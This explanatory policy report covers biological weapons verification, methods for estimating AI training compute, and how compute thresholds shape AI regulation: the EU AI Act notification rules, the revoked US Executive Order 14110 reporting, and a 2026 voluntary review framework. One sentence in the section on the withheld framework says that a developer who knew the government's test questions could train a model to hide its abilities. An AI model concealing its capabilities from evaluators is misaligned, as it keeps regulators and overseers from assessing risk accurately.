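From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work at risk.

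Negotiators of nuclear safeguards had already faced concerns about secrecy. The IAEA model agreement lets a state show sensitive designs to inspectors on its own premises without handing over copies. It also allows a special accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without seeing the process itself. Inspectors have visited private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. A drug company may still lose more from a leaked production method than a power station would from a fuel count, which is a reason to limit inspections but not to rule them out.

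Dual use is a harder problem, because the same equipment can serve peaceful and military ends. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. A material balance can't reliably reveal undeclared production either, because microbes multiply. A state can declare one vial, grow as much as its fermenters hold, and still show one vial at the next stocktaking. Inspectors would have to judge whether a site's equipment, staff and safety measures fit its stated purpose, and a competent government could prepare good answers.

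Supporters reply that a cheating state would have to keep such a story consistent across staff, purchases and buildings, and that inspectors could notice a false story without finding a weapon. They might well have caught the Soviet sites this way. Iraq's case supports the American worry, since clean inspections of declared sites gave a false impression of the whole country. North Korea's case supports the other side, but sampling worked there because plutonium leaves lasting, datable traces. A laboratory can kill a culture and wash it away far more easily than it can remove those traces.

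Another objection to biological inspections is their cost, because many countries have vaccine plants, university laboratories and hospitals with relevant equipment, while few have nuclear reprocessing plants. A biological inspectorate could limit visits per site, as nuclear safeguards do, and pick sites at random, but it would reach only a small share of sites each year. Members already argue over much smaller sums. At the August 2025 meeting, Iran wanted training on the report forms to be held online and a proposed assistance network to be funded by voluntary contributions. Such contributions already pay for most of the outreach, and Feakes warned that the recent progress could be reversed if they stopped.

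Hardly anyone at that meeting defended the reports as sufficient. Russia and Iran both called for legally binding verification. Iran did so two months after inspectors lost access to its nuclear sites. Switzerland suggested turning some of the forms into binding declarations if members agree on a verification system, and Panama thought they could guide on-site inspections.

The working group's mandate covers verification and possible legally binding measures, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. But members decide by consensus, so one government can block any of this. The need for consensus also ended the earlier negotiations on a protocol, according to CBW Events (2025). In December 2025, the members' annual meeting failed to adopt a programme of work after a procedural dispute in which no other delegation openly backed Russia. The working group's August 2026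 session produced a short procedural report and another revision of its draft recommendations. Its next session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the members' annual meeting follows on 14 December, according to CBW Events (2026).

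## How training compute is counted

Training a model does not produce a measurement of the operations used, so developers estimate the total, either from the chips they used or from the model and its training data. The two methods usually agree well enough to show whether a run used closer to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It is harder to agree on which computation to count toward a model's total.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. The way compute is counted can therefore determine whether a developer has to report.

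### Counting from the chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the hardware estimate as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually reach.

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for most language models. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and how long training took has to guess, and could be wrong by a factor of three.

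A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using the wrong peak doubles or halves the compute estimate. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

This method captures everything the chips did, so it still works when developers invent new training techniques. For the same reason, it can't separate work a rule covers from work the rule excludes if both ran on the same chips. It also misses computation on other companies' hardware, such as when a developer pays to use a rival's model over the internet.

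### Counting from the model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. To learn from the token, the training software works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

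C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The formula is for a dense transformer. Transformers are the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only those. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion would overstate training compute twentyfold. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which becomes significant when the training texts are very long.

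A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but outsiders usually can't calculate it because companies often keep the size of their models and datasets secret.

### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta published the inputs for both methods when it released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The second formula gives

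6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware estimate, Meta reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. That is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 78 days on the 16,384 chips Meta used. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the set-up. At 41%, the result is

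(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 19% higher, partly because the other formula uses a shortcut. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count that allows for long texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25. The GPU-hours may also include some work outside the main training run. Chips failed about every three hours during training, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. Both estimates are about four times the European threshold, so the difference doesn't affect whether the model is covered.

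Other models show larger gaps. In 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They cite an earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, but given that standard deviation, some of their own pairs probably differ by more. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. For Llama, it is 4.1 × 10^25.

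The European Commission lets developers choose how they estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Llama's two estimates are close enough that both could meet that standard. Two estimates that differ by a factor of two can't both meet it, so the developer would have to find out which one is wrong.

### What belongs in the count

The AI Act sets its threshold for "cumulative" compute. One of the law's explanatory recitals says this includes compute used for methods meant to improve a model before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but it doesn't say how to count that compute.

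Erben and colleagues propose counting whatever contributes directly to the final model unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. A technique's computation would count if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Developers wouldn't have to track minor techniques in detail if these together used less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asked.

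Under the European Commission's broader rule, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
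|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Exclude if other models could use the data | Include, with discarded samples, unless the data are public |
| Examples a model generates for its own reinforcement learning | Include | Not named, but the general rule covers them |
| Training the larger "teacher" model in distillation | Exclude | Exclude |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Exclude | Exclude |
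| Merging several trained models | Include any shared base once, plus the extra training of each model | Include the training of all the merged models |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it because developers can store the data and use it for many models, just like text written by people. An auditor also can't reliably tell which model wrote a passage. But this exclusion can leave out a lot of compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a developer that keeps only the best tenth of the output uses about 20 FLOP per parameter for every token kept. Training a model of the same size on that token takes only 6 FLOP per parameter.

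In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers or moves, and the software adjusts it to favour those that score well. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11, so a count that left out the games would miss more than 99% of the computation. Both the study and the Commission's general rule include such computation, although the Commission exempts the training of reward models, which score the answers.

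Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger model's ability, yet its count excludes the computation that created that ability. But if the count included that computation, a company that distilled fifty small models from one large one would have to add the large model's full count to each, and a modest translation tool could exceed the threshold.

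The European Commission excludes the compute used for discarded experiments because those experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. Developers also learn from other companies' published failures, and nobody proposes to count the compute used for those.

The two approaches differ most when a developer builds a new model out of existing ones. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because combining models adds little ability beyond that of the parts. The Commission's wording suggests adding all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could hide computation and that regulators might have to change it.

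### When another company changes the model

If the original developer keeps training a model, even after release, the European Commission adds that computation to the same model's total. If another company does the training, it generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the limit for a model above the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

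The limit is set as a share of the original model's training compute because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. But this means that companies using similar amounts of compute can have very different duties. For Llama 3.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the model's total. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama further would normally not take on a developer's duties, while a company that used the same amount to train a model from scratch would have to notify the Commission. Few companies modify models on that scale, and the Commission says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

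### How one rule can decide the outcome

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The developer had an existing model of the same size write 20 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Writing them took

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

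Whether the new model is covered depends on how the rule treats this text:

| Rule for the synthetic text | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it because other models could use it | 0.84 × 10^25 | No |
| Include only the text that the developer kept | 0.88 × 10^25 | No |
| Include everything the model wrote | 1.24 × 10^25 | Yes |

Erben and colleagues propose the first rule, and the European Commission applies the third to data that aren't public. If the developer had instead downloaded the same two trillion tokens from a public website, the Commission's total would also be 0.84 × 10^25. The model would be equally capable in every case. The 30% tolerance adds to the uncertainty, because two honest developers with identical models this close to the threshold could report figures on opposite sides of it.

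### How many models are above the thresholds

The research group Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It puts two of them above 10^26, with an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they are above it. The list covers only models released by mid-2025, so the current counts must be higher.

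Even for that period, the list is partly guesswork. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gives no figure for eight models. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, whose true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

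Forecasts vary even more. In a separate projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Projections by Erben and colleagues for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is of little use to an authority planning its staffing.

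### Does compute still track capability?

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues that training compute is one of the best measures available for deciding which models to examine. It tracks capability and allows early notice, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim thinks that crossing a threshold should trigger closer scrutiny but shouldn't by itself settle how a model is regulated.

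Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. Compute also helps predict a model's average score across many tests, but it predicts any single ability poorly. A government worried mainly about hacking could therefore learn less from a compute count than the overall trend suggests.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and performance was becoming less predictable, with small models often beating larger ones. Erben and colleagues describe one supporting experiment, in which specialised training raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute. But small models seem less flexible than large ones across subjects, so a gain on one test is weak evidence of greater general ability.

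Newer methods weaken the link further. Some models perform better when they compute for longer before answering, and a count of training compute leaves out this extra computation. Developers also put more effort into training after the main run. Erben and colleagues estimate that the first stage of this later training took about 1% as much compute as the main run for Llama. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, they estimate that later training took about 20% of the total. They say they wouldn't have expected this a year earlier and that their recommendations would probably have been different then.

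The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer can design a model to do badly on a test. A threshold based on cost would require rules on whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and regulators would have to adjust it as computing gets cheaper. A rough compute estimate made before training is more useful than a precise measurement made afterwards if the rule is meant to give officials early notice.

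Critics and defenders also disagree about where to set the threshold, partly because they want it to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, while one meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise as their training compute grows. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and would raise the European threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but it would first have to learn that the model exists and might get no early notice.

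The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April experts and EU governments were pressing for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

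## Compute reporting to the United States government since 2023

In early 2024 the United States government required AI developers to report planned training runs. The requirement came from an executive order, which the next president revoked in early 2025, before reporting had become routine. Since June 2026 the government has instead invited developers to submit finished models for review, on terms it refuses to publish.

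### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, so it could not by itself require a company to report anything. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report under the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that act during the Korean War to give the president broad powers over industry for national defence.

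The duty applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so. These are general-purpose models that could do serious harm, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company had to report its current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, and how it protected the training and the parameters against attackers. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

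Until Commerce set its own criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Both thresholds counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not get below them by switching number formats.

Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The 10^20 threshold is a speed, while the 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations. The two are easy to confuse, and an article on the website of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review gave 10^26 as operations per second.

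Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 of the H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster half that size would need 58 days, and its owner would not have had to report it. Cluster reports could therefore have helped officials notice an undeclared training run only if the developer used a very large cluster. Even then, the owner had to report the cluster's size and location, but not who was using it.

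### The 2024 survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. According to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the survey went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models, so a developer the bureau had overlooked would not have received it. This was narrower than Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's description of the survey as requiring companies to report "every time they train a new large language model".

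SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a later letter of objection from a trade association of software and information companies, gives some idea of the bureau's questions. It refers to questions about benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities, and suggests that the bureau also asked about outside evaluators and pausing development.

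In October 2024 the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* announced that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* also reports that major developers and compute providers had answered the survey.

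The department's announcement did not give the number of companies or training runs, or mention any checks on the answers. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, but a count would have revealed very little about any one company. Section 705 of the act also allows the government to check answers by inspecting records and premises and taking sworn testimony. Outsiders do not know whether officials used those powers, so they cannot judge whether the declarations were correct or complete.

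There may not have been many finished models to check. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold, so much of what companies reported about training probably concerned future runs. Reports of plans are useful for early warning, but officials can compare them with what happened only by asking again later. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the exercise a "pilot survey" and announced a proposed rule that would have required companies to answer the questions regularly.

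### The rule proposed in September 2024

The proposed rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It could apply to universities and research centres as well as companies. Anyone covered who planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or a large cluster, within the next six months would have to notify the bureau by email.

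Notifications were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The company had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order but could go beyond them.

A company that had reported once had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report before it could stop filing. This resembles the annual certification that inspectors recommended for foreign gifts, but it would not have helped the bureau find a developer that had never reported. The follow-up procedure dealt with incomplete and unclear answers but included no routine check for false ones.

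The bureau only partly specified how to count compute. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the standard formula does, and it included fine-tuning in its definition of training. But its threshold applied to a "training run", whereas Biden's order counted all the compute used to train a model. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each would have exceeded the order's threshold but could have argued that neither run exceeded the rule's. The bureau also defined training as a process by which a model "learns from data", which doesn't clearly include generating synthetic data.

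For clusters, the bureau raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Without that change, a company could have avoided reporting a huge cluster by splitting it between two neighbouring buildings.

The penalty was a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The maximum fine is less than 0.01% of that, and probably less than the cost of filling in the reports. The prison term might have worried executives more, if they thought prosecutors would ever seek it.

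### What companies objected to

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took this to mean a maximum of 333 hours per company and said its members would need more. But 333 hours is the average if all 15 companies report. If only five did, the average would be 1,000 hours. Even 1,000 hours, at an assumed $150 an hour, would cost $150,000, about 0.1% of the cost of the training run above. The burden could matter more to a company that owned a reportable cluster but trained no large models.

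The Chamber wanted annual reports, and SIIA asked for annual or half-yearly ones. Annual reports could miss an entire training run. If a company reported each January on its plans for the next six months, it would not have to mention a run planned for September, and a run as long as Llama 3.1's, about 78 days, would end before the next report. Half-yearly reports would cover the whole year, but officials could still miss a run that a company planned and started between two reports.

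Both groups also worried about secrecy. SIIA objected to sending details of unreleased models by email, even in encrypted attachments, because an intruder who got into the mailbox might find the password in another message. The objection seems fair, since the rule was partly meant to protect models from theft, and a secure website would have solved the problem. The Chamber asked the bureau to exempt the reports from public information requests, though the bureau had already promised to treat them as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

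SIIA also warned that the bureau might collect more information than it could use, and asked it to adopt a common method of counting compute that several leading AI developers had agreed on. Acting on these points would have made the reports easier to read and compare.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) argued on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that a compute threshold may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. Evidence that later training and better methods can improve small models supports the first point. The second point was weak in 2024, when reaching the threshold took a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would become stronger as computing became cheaper.

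Some respondents wanted the rule to go further. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the policy research institute IAPS recommended a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. An engineer who knew about an undeclared training run could then have told the bureau, which otherwise depended almost entirely on what companies chose to declare.

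### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked the bureau to withdraw the whole rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act is for emergencies, and that AI is not an emergency. The government had traditionally used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, including one of the AI industry in 1994, whereas the proposed duty had no end date.

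Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, answered that section 705 is worded very broadly and does not forbid continuous surveys. Congress has also extended the act's definition of "national defense" to cover areas such as homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from weapons production, including supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

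The bureau tried to stay close to the act's original purpose by arguing that military suppliers would need AI models, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether enemies could steal them. Bullock's reading of the text is persuasive, but no court ruled on it, and a long record of one-off surveys does not establish that a permanent reporting duty is lawful.

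A lawsuit was unlikely in any case. Bullock thought probably only the companies covered by the rule could sue, and the leading developers had not opposed compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for half-yearly reports and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the bureau to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security. Both companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so the rule would have burdened them less than a developer with no such practice.

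Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. Congress had not enacted the requirements themselves, so a new president could end them without a congressional vote.

### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, which lists 14110 among its revocations. His letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also identifies Order 14148 as the source of the revocation. The OECD (2026), in its database of AI policies, instead credits Executive Order 14179, which was issued on 23 January. The text of that order in the Federal Register (2025) refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" and directs officials to review everything that agencies had done under it.

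The proposed rule never became final. In November 2024, two months before the change of president, AGORA's database of AI laws and policies still listed it as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The 2024 survey was a single request, so it created no continuing duty to report.

The two models that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, came out in the months after the revocation. The duty to report therefore ended about when the first models crossed its threshold, which makes it hard to know whether reporting worked. The government never had to decide what to do about a developer that had failed to report such a model. Section 117 remained law when its enforcement lapsed, but a later administration that wanted reports on AI training would first have to recreate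 the duty to report.

### Reports by cloud providers

Biden's order also provided for a form of third-party reporting. It told the Commerce Secretary to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model on their computers, and to identify the customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the provider the same information, so a customer could not avoid a report simply by renting through a reseller.

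Like a bank, a cloud provider already holds the records it would have to report and gains less from secrecy than its customer does. But it may fear that reporting would drive foreign customers to competitors abroad.

The interim threshold left a large gap, however, because it counted a run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign developer that rented half that capacity for twice as long would fall outside the duty. A developer could also divide its work between two providers, neither of which would see the whole run. The duty covered only foreign customers, so the government would still have had to rely on American developers, who were training most of the largest models, to report their own runs.

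Commerce proposed a cloud rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order. Unlike the developers' reports, the rule was based on emergency economic powers and a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. Trump stated in his letter to the Speaker that this emergency remains in effect. A president who wanted reports on foreign customers could therefore use the same legal basis again without settling the argument over the Defense Production Act.

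### The voluntary framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies decide which models qualify by testing how well they can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. Compared with the rule proposed in 2024, the review comes much later in a model's development:

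| | Rule proposed in 2024 | Framework of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under it | More than 10^26 operations in training | Results of classified tests of cyber ability |
| When the government learns of the model | Up to six months before training | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Text | Public | Secret |

A small model that is unusually good at hacking could qualify for review in 2026, whereas the 2024 rule would not have covered it. But officials depend on the developer to bring the model to them. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

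The government also has compulsory powers, and it used them ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under its export control powers, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that is suing for the framework's text. Within 90 minutes Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy states that the government had never used this power to control access to an AI model. The bureau first let a limited group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on both models on 30 June. Protect Democracy also believes that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit distribution of its newest models.

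After that, developers had more reason to volunteer, because a company that skipped the review risked a sudden shutdown after release. But they also had a reason not to, because a review could reveal abilities that might lead officials to restrict the model. The same fear of consequences keeps some travellers from declaring cash. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether developers expect the government to learn about their models anyway. The government will almost certainly learn about the models of a famous company that sells them to millions of people.

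The export control directive cannot replace training reports, because it applied to models already in public use, whereas a report of planned training comes before there is a model to shut down.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House finished the framework by the start of August 2026 but did not publish it. Officials briefed a handful of companies and told them it would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that companies that weren't briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. A small or new developer may not know that the government would want to see its model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

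Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies in the case, withheld every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the 30 records totalled 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long.

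One of the exemptions the government claims for those seven pages is for classified information. This is hard to reconcile with its position in August, when an unnamed White House official explained why the framework would stay private by telling reporters that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Protect Democracy wants the government to disclose the procedure, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal basis, but not the tests or the thresholds. The government has a good reason to keep its tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. The information Protect Democracy wants would reveal much less about how to pass a test, and developers need some of it to know what the government expects.

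Neither the government nor the companies have to publish what a review found or say who took part, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. In June, administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the new order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

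The framework might also ask developers about their training compute, but only the government and the companies it has briefed would know whether it does. Congress could write a public duty into law, which would survive a change of president better than an executive order. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill the Congressional Research Service described in July, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, but an evaluation at that stage would not give officials notice of planned training.

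## Notification of large models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's reporting duty is part of a law, the AI Act, so a new leader cannot end it by signing an order, as President Trump did with the American one. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received or which models they concern.

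### From the threshold to the notification

Article 51 of the act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the act presumes that they do if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

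Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply as soon as a model meets the condition, even if its developer has not notified officials. Officials learn from the notification which developers have these duties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. A developer with the figures ready should therefore report before the two weeks are up. The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the condition. If the Commission learns of a model that the developer hasn't reported, it can designate the model without a notification.

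A developer can argue in its notification that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, for instance with evidence that it is much less capable than the leading models. Safety measures generally don't count as evidence, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents. The developer has to meet all the duties while the European Commission considers the argument. If the Commission itself designated the model, the developer has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

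Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The notifications go to officials, but a public list would let outsiders notice if a model was missing.

### When a developer "knows"

The act does not define when a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold. According to one of its recitals, developers have to allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends. The Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start a large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the Commission's guidelines.

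Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer's knowledge becomes firmer:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate size, the most compute it could use | Very high uncertainty |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The design, rough number of parameters, amount of data | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
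| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design tested in small training runs | The method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final set-up and the chips set aside for it | Little time for officials to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of the chips | Developer has already committed large resources |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final total | Too late for prevention |

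Erben and colleagues recommend notifying at the fourth point. By then the developer has a reliable estimate and has committed the chips, but has not yet used most of the compute. Notifying at the first or second point would give officials more time, but some of the planned models would change or never be built. The timings are approximate because companies keep their development processes secret, and Erben and colleagues inferred the timings partly from the fact that anyone spending this much money has to plan.

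Even the fourth point gives officials little or no notice before training starts. If a developer commits its chips three days before training and then takes the full two weeks to notify, the notification arrives on day 11 of the run. That is still much earlier than if the developer waited until the model passed the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would have passed it about three weeks into its 78 days of training, putting the deadline at about five weeks. The rule the United States proposed in 2024 would have given officials up to six months' notice. A provisional notice followed by a firm one would give the EU similar warning, but would add paperwork and cause some false alarms.

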